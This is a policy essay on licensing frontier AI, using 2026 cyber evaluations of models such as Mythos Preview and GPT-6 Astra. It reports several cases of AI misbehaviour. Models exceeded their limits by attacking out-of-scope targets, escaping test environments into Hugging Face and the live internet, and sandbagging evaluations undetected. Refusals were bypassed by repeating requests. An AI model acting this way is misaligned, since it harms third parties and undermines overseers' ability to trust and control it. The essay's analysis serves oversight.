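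### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and restricted access to it. According to Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, the company suggested that the model was too dangerous for public release. Anthropic also announced Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with other companies, including rival AI labs.

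The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its own results that month. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each exercise tests a single skill, so AISI also ran the model on "The Last Ones," a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network and has to work out the rest of the attack itself.

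Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies if someone directed it to and gave it access to their networks. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company, because nobody was defending the simulated network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

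Under the Romney group's framework, Mythos Preview would most likely have received a license for vetted customers only. This assumes that Anthropic used more than 10^26 operations to train it, which is probable for a frontier model of 2026. The framework would have ruled out open release for a model this good at hacking. A license for "limited public use" would have depended on how well the safeguards worked, and Anthropic apparently didn't think a public release was safe yet.

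A license would therefore have put the model roughly where Anthropic had already put it. It would still have changed a few things:

- Anthropic could widen access whenever it liked. With a license for vetted customers, it would presumably have had to go back to the oversight body first.
- The decision about who counted as a vetted customer would no longer have been Anthropic's alone.
- Anthropic's competitors would have faced the same rule.

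The rule for competitors matters most, because one company's restraint is worth much less once others can offer the same abilities, which happened quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with AISI published by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office, reports that four publicly released models with closed weights had done so by August. Their developers had put safeguards on the public versions, so an oversight body might reasonably have approved them for wider use than Mythos Preview. But the body would have compared the models itself, using evidence from all the companies.

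It is less clear how the other three proposals would have applied. Microsoft wanted developers to limit access according to the remaining risk, which suggests the same result. Altman's agency would have had to add hacking to its list of dangerous capabilities before it could object. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework might have let Anthropic release Mythos Preview to everyone, because it gives no grounds for refusing a particular model.

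### Where would the pass mark be?

Suppose the oversight body had ruled that any model able to complete The Last Ones in more than half its runs may be released only to vetted customers. None of the proposals contains such a rule, but a regulator that uses tests needs something like it. Mythos Preview would have been below that threshold in April, when it completed 30% of its runs, but in May AISI reported that a newer version had exceeded it by completing 6 of 10.

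Ten runs are too few to support either decision. The number that matters is the model's underlying success rate, meaning the share of runs it would complete if AISI could repeat the test thousands of times. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10, the lower end is the rate at which a model would get 3 or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and that is about 7%. The upper end is the rate at which it would get 3 or fewer only 2.5% of the time, about 65%. The same calculation for other results from 2026 gives:

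| Model | Simulated network | Runs completed | 95% interval | Which side of 50%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | Unsettled |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | Unsettled |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% | Below |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy (harder) | 12 of 12 | 74–100% | Above |

The two intervals for Mythos Preview overlap for most of their length, and both include 50%. A model with an underlying completion rate of exactly 50% would complete 3 or fewer runs out of 10 about 17% of the time, and 6 or more about 38% of the time. A developer that lost its public license over the May result could fairly attribute the loss to bad luck.

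Despite the overlap, the newer version was probably better, because it also completed AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the April version had never done. But a license would depend on whether the newer version scored above 50%, and being better than the April version doesn't establish that.

About 100 runs would narrow the interval to roughly 10 percentage points on either side of a result near 50%. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 100 runs would cost around $8,500. Even if a newer model cost ten times as much to run, its developer could easily afford 100 runs.

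Deciding what the test should be is much harder. AISI capped each run at 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the cap, and AISI expects that a larger budget would improve results further, especially for recent models. The pass mark would therefore have to specify a token budget, which a well-funded attacker could exceed.

The law would also have to settle when an update needs a new license, because the April and May results came from two versions of the same model, Mythos Preview. AISI notes that a later version of a model can change its estimates significantly without any new release. If a license covered the model by name, customers would have received the May version when the oversight body had approved only the April one.

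The answers to old test questions can also end up in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company then built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws because it was worried about contamination. An oversight body that used a published test would have the same worry about every applicant.

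### How quickly a test goes out of date

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend. Romney's bill of December 2024 would have given its new office a year to design an evaluation. Even at the slower rate of doubling every 4.7 months, the length of task that models could complete would have grown almost sixfold in that year.

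AISI's experience with its next test suggests that this is a practical problem. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a company doing sensitive research, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. The network was much better protected than The Last Ones, and its builders had not planted a route to the goal. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one more run cut short by an unrelated fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

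The typical successful run cost $168 and took about 15 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 43 hours with its predecessor. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

With results like these, the argument would be about what the test represents, not about confidence intervals. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, AISI had turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The simulated company also had no cloud services, which is unusual today. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology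 officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Both of Haigh's points seem right, though they would support opposing responses from an oversight body. The body could reasonably treat the Zero Energy result as enough reason to require strict safeguards, but it would have a weaker case for treating the result as proof that release would cause a disaster.

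### A dangerous ability or weak safeguards?

OpenAI announced on September 1 that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical," a level of cybersecurity capability that no OpenAI model had reached before. The company's internal safety rules, called the Preparedness Framework, define the level by two abilities, either of which is enough:

- The model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working attacks for them, whatever the severity of the flaw, without human help.
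- The model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, from start to finish, when a person gives it only a general goal.

As evidence, OpenAI reported that Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. Zero Energy later provided some independent support for the second criterion, though that test had limits.

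This is close to the capability threshold that Altman told the Senate he preferred, except that his company wrote the definition and decided when its own model met it. OpenAI also decided that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model. It began the release on September 3, limiting advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and then to vetted defenders. In effect, OpenAI gave Astra two of the tiers in the Romney group's framework at once, with a restricted version for the public and a fuller one for people who protect computer systems.

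Whether an oversight body would have agreed depends on whether it had to judge the model's capabilities or its safeguards. A capability test measures what a model can do, so testers switch off the filters to keep refusals from hiding an ability. A safeguard test measures what a determined user can get out of the model with everything switched on. Astra would fail almost any strict capability test, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI could safely sell access to it. Under the Romney group's framework, the oversight body would judge only whether the safeguards are sufficient, so Zero Energy, which AISI ran with the cyber safeguards disabled, would not by itself have been a reason for refusal.

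AISI's September tests of Astra show how easily people could confuse the two. AISI used a simulation to test whether the model would attack targets that nobody had asked it to attack, with its cyber classifiers (the filters meant to block such activity) turned off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on the simulated software supply chain, in which an attacker tampers with code that other people will use, in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state clearly which systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked others.

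The 29.2% figure is better read as a measure of how much OpenAI's standard safeguards have to block than as the chance that the public version of Astra would do this, since those safeguards are designed to prevent it. The figure matters a great deal where the safeguards are missing, such as on a thief's computer or in some of the developer's own tests. AISI also warned that Astra might have noticed that its surroundings were simulated and behaved differently as a result.

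OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An oversight body would have to decide whether 91.5% was enough. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 59%. This isn't an estimate of the actual risk, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also has other filters and staff who look for abuse. But a refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts an attacker can make before the account is closed.

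The results also depend on who chooses the test. OpenAI built its own tests of whether a model would attack surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of those tests and Astra in none, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. In AISI's simulations, the two models ranked in the opposite order. Both findings may well be correct for the settings they cover. On September 9, OpenAI added a caution to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in every setting.

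Under Romney's bill, the developer would have run an evaluation designed by the government, so it at least could not have picked the test. Altman's plan and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework left open who would pick it. An applicant under either might have submitted OpenAI's result of zero, and the oversight body would have needed AISI's result of 29.2% to see the problem.

A low score on a licensing test is also weaker evidence of safety if the model can fake one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly in evaluations without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra breaks safety restrictions more than its predecessor in ordinary use.

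### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents came from one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations. They had been working on a set of hacking exercises and got out of the test environment. Astra was not one of the models involved.

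A license that applied only to release would not have covered this, because OpenAI was running the agents internally and not offering them to anyone. Even if OpenAI had held a license to sell the same model, that license would have governed what customers could do with it, not how OpenAI used it internally.

The Romney group's framework has a gap between notification and licensing, as MIRI had warned. OpenAI would have notified the oversight body before training and applied for a license before release, and the intrusion took place between the two. The framework's cybersecurity standards would have applied during development, but they were meant to prevent leaks and theft.

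The other proposals might have done better, depending on how Congress filled in the details:

- Altman's written testimony covers the development of models as well as their release, so his agency could have set conditions for internal testing. He never described any.
- Microsoft's plan has checkpoints during training and security standards for the data center. Those standards mainly protect the model from outsiders, but rules on network connections would also help keep agents in.
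- Blumenthal and Hawley's license would have applied to OpenAI as a company, so its risk-management duties would have been in force every day. OpenAI would also have had to report the incident, whereas in fact the victim disclosed it first.

The measures OpenAI took afterward are a good guide to what such conditions could require. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it isolated its systems better, controlled their network connections and expanded monitoring. It kept one large training run on hold until August 28. By the time it released Astra, OpenAI also required models to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether they respect their instructions and limits, before anyone could use them internally. A licensing law could impose a similar requirement, but OpenAI runs this one itself and can remove it.

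OpenAI believes, based on later testing, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the intrusion. If that is true, OpenAI already had adequate safeguards but wasn't using them where they were needed, and a fairly modest legal duty could have prevented the intrusion. However, the claim comes from the company responsible and relies on a reconstruction of the event.

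A developer has to turn off some of the public safeguards to measure what a model can do, as AISI and CAISI also do, so the rule could not require them to stay on at all times. A better rule would let a developer switch off the filters only if it strengthens the containment, for example by cutting the test off from the internet and having someone able to stop the test immediately.

Government testers would need the same rule. On July 28, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI later disclosed that in 10 of the 122 runs, an agent had taken unauthorized action on the live internet against real people and organizations. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during its cyber evaluations, because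 a mistake had left a test environment connected to the internet.

These incidents count somewhat against any scheme that relies on testing before release. The more tests a law requires, and the more testers run them, the more often somebody will run a capable model with its filters off. Testing is still worth doing, because a developer that doesn't test will learn what its model can do only after customers are using it. But a licensing law would have to treat the tests themselves as hazardous, and none of the four proposals does.

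### How long would a restriction matter?

Requiring a license for Mythos Preview or Astra would have held back only those models, not later models from other developers. This matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The estimate rests mainly on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on AISI's tests of single skills, and about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on its simulated networks. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it is based on fewer tests.

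If the same gap held for later models, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between about August and November 2026, and Astra between January and April 2027. AISI expects that open-weight models may reach abilities comparable to the Astra models' in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*. But AISI measured the gap using models released before the large jump in April, and cautioned that the gap doesn't predict whether open-weight developers can repeat that jump.

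The first evidence after the estimate was mixed. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. According to CAISI, K3 completed The Last Ones once in 10 attempts, a little over three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. On average K3 reached step 17, close to where Claude Opus 4.6 had stopped, which would put it about five months behind. It was much weaker at turning known flaws into working attacks. In 41 exercises of this kind, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. The gap therefore depends on the skill, so an attacker who needed new exploits would have had to wait longer than one who wanted to move through a badly protected network.

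Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight Chinese model, occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the older Claude models. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get nearly as far.

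A US licensing law could not have kept Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3 in China. Congress could have forbidden American companies to host the model, but attackers could still have downloaded it elsewhere. A training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations might also have excluded some of the cyber-capable models, as it would have excluded DeepSeek-V3.

So for a leading American model, a restriction would probably have mattered for months rather than years. The value of that delay depends on what defenders do with it. If companies can use the restricted model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers have anything similar, even four months is valuable. The delay would help much less at a hospital with old equipment that nobody can update. The licensing process could also use up much of the time. Under Romney's bill, the government could have taken up to 90 days to review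 a model, which is about three months of a four-to-seven-month gap. Defenders would gain nothing from that period if they also had to wait for the decision.

The restriction would do the most good by stopping an American developer from publishing the leading model's weights, because publication would immediately close the gap between that model and open-weight models. The case for limiting a hosted version to vetted customers would weaken as open-weight models caught up. Romney's bill partly accounted for this, because its baseline would have risen with the abilities of smaller models. If an open-weight model below the compute threshold had become as good at hacking as Astra, the government would have had trouble justifying a ban on Astra.

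## What are the objections to licensing, and the replies?

The main argument for licensing is that some of the harm a frontier model could do is irreversible. A court can make a developer pay for the damage from a cyberattack, but it can't retrieve published weights or a model that has copied itself onto computers around the world. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues applied this argument to future systems that could escape human control. They wrote that governments "must be prepared to license their development" and to halt it if a system shows worrying abilities. They wanted strict rules to take effect automatically once AI reaches certain capabilities, so that people who disagree about the speed of progress could still agree on the law.

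Developers also know far more about their models than a regulator does, and even they can miss things. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, points out that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is on sale, and that models spread quickly. Its examples of dangerous abilities include hacking skills that could cause a catastrophe, although it says that finding software flaws might ultimately help defenders more than attackers. Bengio and his co-authors doubted that governments could quickly learn to test for all of this, so they would have the developer make a safety case, much as Marcus had proposed to the Senate. A safety case is easier to make for a less capable model, so most of the burden would fall on the dangerous ones.

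The third argument is that requiring approval gives companies stronger incentives than fines do. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a company has to test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may continue. Under this system, a company will usually run more tests than it otherwise would. It also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because it will soon need approval for another product. Rich technology companies can budget for fines, as the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out.

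ControlAI, an advocacy group that warns of human extinction from AI, has proposed a broader system than any of the four main proposals. The ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* brief calls for three licenses:

| License | Who would need it | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Developers of models above 10^25 training operations | A detailed plan for managing risks, including how to shut the system down |
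| Compute | Cloud providers and data centers that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second | Hardware tracking and customer checks |
| Application | Developers who build applications on a licensed model | A declaration of the purpose and sector, with automatic approval if the application closely resembles a licensed one |

ControlAI would also ban some abilities in all AI systems, even those below the threshold: surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, improving other AI systems, and escaping the environment the developer assigned. The regulator could also forbid a system's access to outside networks. These rules would have applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because developers would need the training license before a model exists and the bans would apply whether or not it is released.

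The compute license covers too much. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, so 100 of them would reach the threshold. A data center of that size would need just over three years to carry out 10^25 operations, so many license holders could not realistically train a covered model. ControlAI may have wanted to stop developers from splitting a large training run among small data centers, but the brief doesn't explain the threshold.

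### Would licensing protect the biggest companies?

In September 2023, the libertarian magazine Reason made the usual case against licensing, which is that large companies can afford to deal with the bureaucracy and can influence the requirements so that newcomers can't meet them. Such influence is a form of regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the companies it is supposed to regulate.

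Guha and colleagues cite evidence from medicine. In a sample of drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018, the median cost of bringing one to market was $1.141 billion. Another study found that makers of new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established companies. Lobbying by physicians' groups is also linked to a higher chance that a state licenses health care occupations.

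The drug figure is a poor guide to the cost of an AI license because it includes research that a company would have to do anyway, and because clinical trials take years. Carpenter and Ezell note that the main cost of this kind of regulation comes from the required experiments rather than the agency's decision. A hundred runs of a simulated cyberattack cost thousands of dollars, although a full safety case would cost much more.

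Supporters of licensing reply that a high threshold would exempt small companies. This is a good answer to the complaint about cost, because a company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations can also pay for an application. Most of the proposals would not require a license for a startup that builds on someone else's model, though ControlAI's would unless the startup's product qualified for automatic approval. However, Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argues that Altman's plan would leave too much unregulated because it would license only the most capable models.

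The replies to the objection about regulatory capture are weaker. Conflict-of-interest rules like Blumenthal and Hawley's wouldn't give the agency its own source of information. It would still rely on applicants for much of what it knew, and Carpenter and Ezell note that developers are reluctant to share details of their models and have incentives to share less. ControlAI's proposal to fund the regulator through fees on the companies it regulates would make the problem worse. There are only a handful of large developers, so losing one could leave the agency short of money.

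Carpenter and Ezell also suspect that approval regulation works best in an industry with few companies, because the agency can keep track of them all. If they are right, a licensing agency might have a practical reason to prefer the concentrated market that its critics fear. Congress could reduce the danger by funding the agency from taxes and paying testers who don't work for the applicants. Even so, supporters answer the objection about cost more convincingly than the one about capture, where the critics still have the stronger argument.

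### Can an agency measure what it has to certify?

Carpenter and Ezell found that the comparison with the FDA, popular with supporters of licensing, fits frontier AI badly in several respects.

A drug stays the same molecule after approval, whereas developers update their models and customers connect them to new tools. The agency would have to decide when a changed model needs a new license. It would also have trouble learning from accidents, because a report about one version might not apply to another. The FDA gets much better statistics because thousands of patients take the same drug.

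The FDA also knows fairly well what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, so researchers have developed standard ways to measure liver damage and estimate its probability. For some AI risks, experts can describe the harm but can't estimate its probability. There may be other harms that no one has thought of. Regulators faced this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when they tested whether financial institutions could survive a downturn but did not consider a large enough fall in house prices.

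Another objection is that licensing rules would be hard to enforce. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing similar exists for AI. Even the FDA has trouble with enforcement after it approves a drug. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, the manufacturers had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

Developers might also try to defeat the tests. Guha and colleagues warn that a company could subtly modify a model so that it fails a benchmark but keeps the underlying ability. A company would have reason to do this if a high score meant more regulation.

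Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that licensing is impossible, and they expect better tests and experience with other AI rules to help. Supporters of licensing have offered two stronger replies.

- **The developer should bear the uncertainty.** If nobody knows whether a model is safe, Bengio and his co-authors would not assume that it is. But they also acknowledge that tests can reveal a dangerous ability and can't reliably rule one out. An agency that demanded proof of safety might therefore never approve a powerful model. If it demanded less, it would have to decide how much doubt to accept, which is the problem it started with.
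- **The power to refuse creates the evidence.** Amy Kapczynski, who advised the AI Now Institute's project, has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The same might happen with AI. Carpenter and Ezell's history partly supports her, since agencies can insist on good tests because companies need their approval. But the FDA's standards also developed alongside pharmacology and cancer research, and a licensing law can't guarantee that the science of AI testing will advance as well.

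The objection is convincing against a general safety license like Marcus's, because an agency can't yet certify that a general-purpose model is safe for everything people might do with it. It is much less convincing against a license limited to a few dangerous abilities. An agency can measure whether a model takes over a simulated network, for example, as AISI did in 2026, though the pass mark would still be debatable.

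Even supporters of licensing want the government to prepare first. *Certified Safe* favors seriously considering approval regulation, but lists steps the government should pursue before applying it to frontier models. Guha and colleagues suggest starting with regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. Companies and regulators would learn what the tests can show before any product's approval depended on the results.

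### How much would waiting cost?

Licensing also delays useful models. The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a medical treatment, because the model might speed up work across the whole economy. The essay's examples include finding cyber vulnerabilities, so delay could also leave defenders worse off.

The FDA's record shows that an agency can speed up its reviews. Its median review of a drug application took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, Guha and colleagues report, and a standard review took 10.1 months in 2018. Researchers thought the agency might have saved some of that time by relying on weaker evidence. Even ten months is longer than the lead in hacking ability that AISI estimated the best closed models had over open-weight ones in July 2026.

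But developers can face delays without a licensing law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote in 2026 that export controls had made Anthropic's Claude Fable unavailable for weeks, and that OpenAI had delayed ChatGPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. Outsiders did not know what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Yet the executive order that set up the evaluations expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to a Hoover Institution paper.

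Cato opposes an "FDA for AI" but thinks this informal process might be worse in some respects. That supports licensing if the alternative is official pressure with no rules, because a statute could set a deadline and require the agency to publish its criteria and explain a refusal. It doesn't support licensing over leaving developers alone, which Cato would presumably prefer.

### What about open weights and concentrated power?

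Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made one of the earliest detailed cases against Altman's idea. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they compared licensing to efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, because only approved companies could build the most advanced models. They thought the government couldn't enforce such a rule and that it would benefit only incumbents.

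It is hard to argue both that licensing would keep competitors out and that anyone could ignore it. Both could be true if only honest developers obeyed, so that a university gave up a project that an anonymous group then completed. This is plausible for small, cheap models, but less so for a training run of 10^26 operations, which would be hard to hide.

Other critics argue that openness makes AI safer. Guha and colleagues, citing a 2023 essay by Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, point out that openness has helped people find and fix cybersecurity problems. In *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation* (2024), an AI researcher credits the open-source community with most of the recent progress in AI safety. The researcher wants rules that favor new companies over established ones, because spreading power more widely seems safer.

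The comparison with open-source software fails for a model that is good at hacking. Developers can publish a fix for a flaw in an open program, and users have good reason to install it. If an open-weight model turns out to write effective attack code, its developers can publish a safer version, but attackers will keep the old one.

The objection about research is stronger, but most of that research doesn't need the most dangerous models. A high licensing threshold would leave many open models for researchers to study. For licensed models, Bengio and his co-authors would require developers to let outside auditors examine and retrain them. This would preserve some independent scrutiny, but fewer people could take part, and whoever chose the auditors could exclude those likely to be critical.

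Licensing still risks concentrating power. If a few companies have abilities that nobody else may lawfully publish, they gain commercially and politically, and so does the government that decides who gets a license. None of the four main proposals deals with this adequately. The risk is a reason to keep the restricted category small and to review a license refusal when comparable open models appear, but it doesn't justify publishing the weights of a model that can break into well-defended systems.

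### Would a registry be enough?

In July 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry for large AI models because they thought the government couldn't regulate what it couldn't see. Hadfield still supports the idea in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). Developers would have to register their most advanced models before deploying them in the US, starting with models just beyond GPT-4.

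A developer would tell the government how much compute and data it had used, where the data came from, how many parameters the model had, what tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The information would be confidential. The developer wouldn't have to pass a test or meet a safety standard.

Companies that buy AI models would have to check that the models were registered, much as employers check that new employees may legally work in the country. A developer that didn't register would therefore lose customers. The government could also suspend a registration if it discovered a serious danger, and buyers would then have to stop using the model, which Hadfield calls an "off-switch." The off-switch may require technology that lets a customer verify the registration every time it sends the model a request.

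Registration would be cheaper than licensing and avoid most of the measurement problem, since the agency could collect evidence before deciding what to prohibit. But Guha and colleagues note that somebody has to check whether the registrations are accurate. Sponsors of clinical trials have to report their results to a federal database, but in one sample almost 55% of the trials broke the reporting rules, and officials avoided punishing anyone. However, there is evidence that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register.

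A registry is the better first step if the government mainly lacks information. It doesn't replace a license for the most dangerous models, because the government could act only after learning about a danger. The off-switch would work for a hosted model but not for weights that a criminal had already downloaded. A registry triggered by deployment also wouldn't have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

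The power to suspend a registration also makes the scheme stricter than it sounds. The developer doesn't have to wait for approval at the start, but a suspension can shut it out of the market just as losing a license would. Congress would still have to decide which dangers are serious enough to justify suspension.

Hadfield treats registration and licensing as compatible. She was one of Bengio's co-authors on the paper that called for registration and for governments to be ready to license. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have also proposed licensing private regulators instead of AI models. The government would set a goal, for example that a model must not make building a biological weapon easier for terrorists than existing tools do. Licensed companies would then compete to turn the goal into tests and apply them to developers. This could bring in expertise that the government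 lacks, but developers would choose which company regulates them, so the companies would have a reason to be lenient unless the government checked their work closely.

### What if the developer is abroad?

A US licensing requirement doesn't bind a foreign developer that has no business in the country. Guha and colleagues expect American demand for AI to encourage foreign companies to avoid the rules. They compare this to Nvidia, which responded to export controls by designing slower chips that it could still sell to China.

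Hadfield's rule for buyers would help here. If Congress applied it to licenses, a foreign developer would need a license to sell to American companies. The rule would probably keep a bank from buying a customer service chatbot from an unlicensed developer, but it wouldn't stop someone from using an unlicensed model to attack the bank.

The objection is therefore strongest for cyber misuse. It is weak against rules for a developer's own security and testing, because Chinese competition doesn't make it safer for an American company to run internet-connected hacking agents.

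### Would refusing a license violate the First Amendment?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. Requiring a license to publish a model could be a prior restraint if the model counts as speech, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether it does.

The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but federal export rules required a license to put the source code on the internet. In 1999 a divided panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him. The majority found that programmers use source code to communicate ideas, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, without firm deadlines or adequate court review.

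The case supports AI developers less than people sometimes suggest. The judges said they were not deciding that all software is speech. The court then withdrew the opinion so a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government loosened its export rules and the larger panel never ruled. The 1999 decision is therefore not binding precedent.

Model weights also differ from the source code in *Bernstein*, which a programmer could read and learn from. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads that way. A developer would have a stronger free-speech argument for the code and research paper that accompany the weights. Its argument would probably be weaker for a hosted model, since the government would be restricting a commercial service rather than a publication.

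The reason for refusing a license would also affect how easily the agency could defend the refusal. Altman's first example of a dangerous capability was the ability to change people's beliefs. Refusing a license because a model can do that would come close to regulating speech for its persuasiveness. It would be easier to defend a refusal because a model can take control of computers, since that reason concerns what the code does.

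*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* concludes that the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs but doesn't rule out regulation. That seems right, though the outcome would depend heavily on how Congress wrote the law. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework has no standard for refusing a dangerous model and no deadline, so a law that copied it would be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. The Romney group's bill of December 2024 limited the grounds for refusal to five risks, gave the government 90 days to decide, and required an explanation.

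Licensing could lose much of its appeal if a court treated a model as speech. It is attractive largely because the developer has to prove that its model is safe. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that the censor had to go to court promptly and prove its case. If the same rule applied to AI models, the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous.

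Developers would also have a right to fair procedures. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* advises the government to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. Otherwise the agency and the developer could end up in court over whether the developer was entitled to a hearing before losing its license.

### Can the agency be independent of the president?

A federal licensing agency for frontier AI probably could not be independent of the president in the traditional sense. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not prevent the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed Congress to protect them from such firings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause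 Removal Protections* (2026).

The Court ruled only on the FTC, but its reasoning applies to other agencies. It held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, for example by issuing regulations, deciding cases or suing. A body that wrote safety rules for AI developers and ruled on their applications would almost certainly be exercising executive power. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld job protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition," which a new AI agency would not have.

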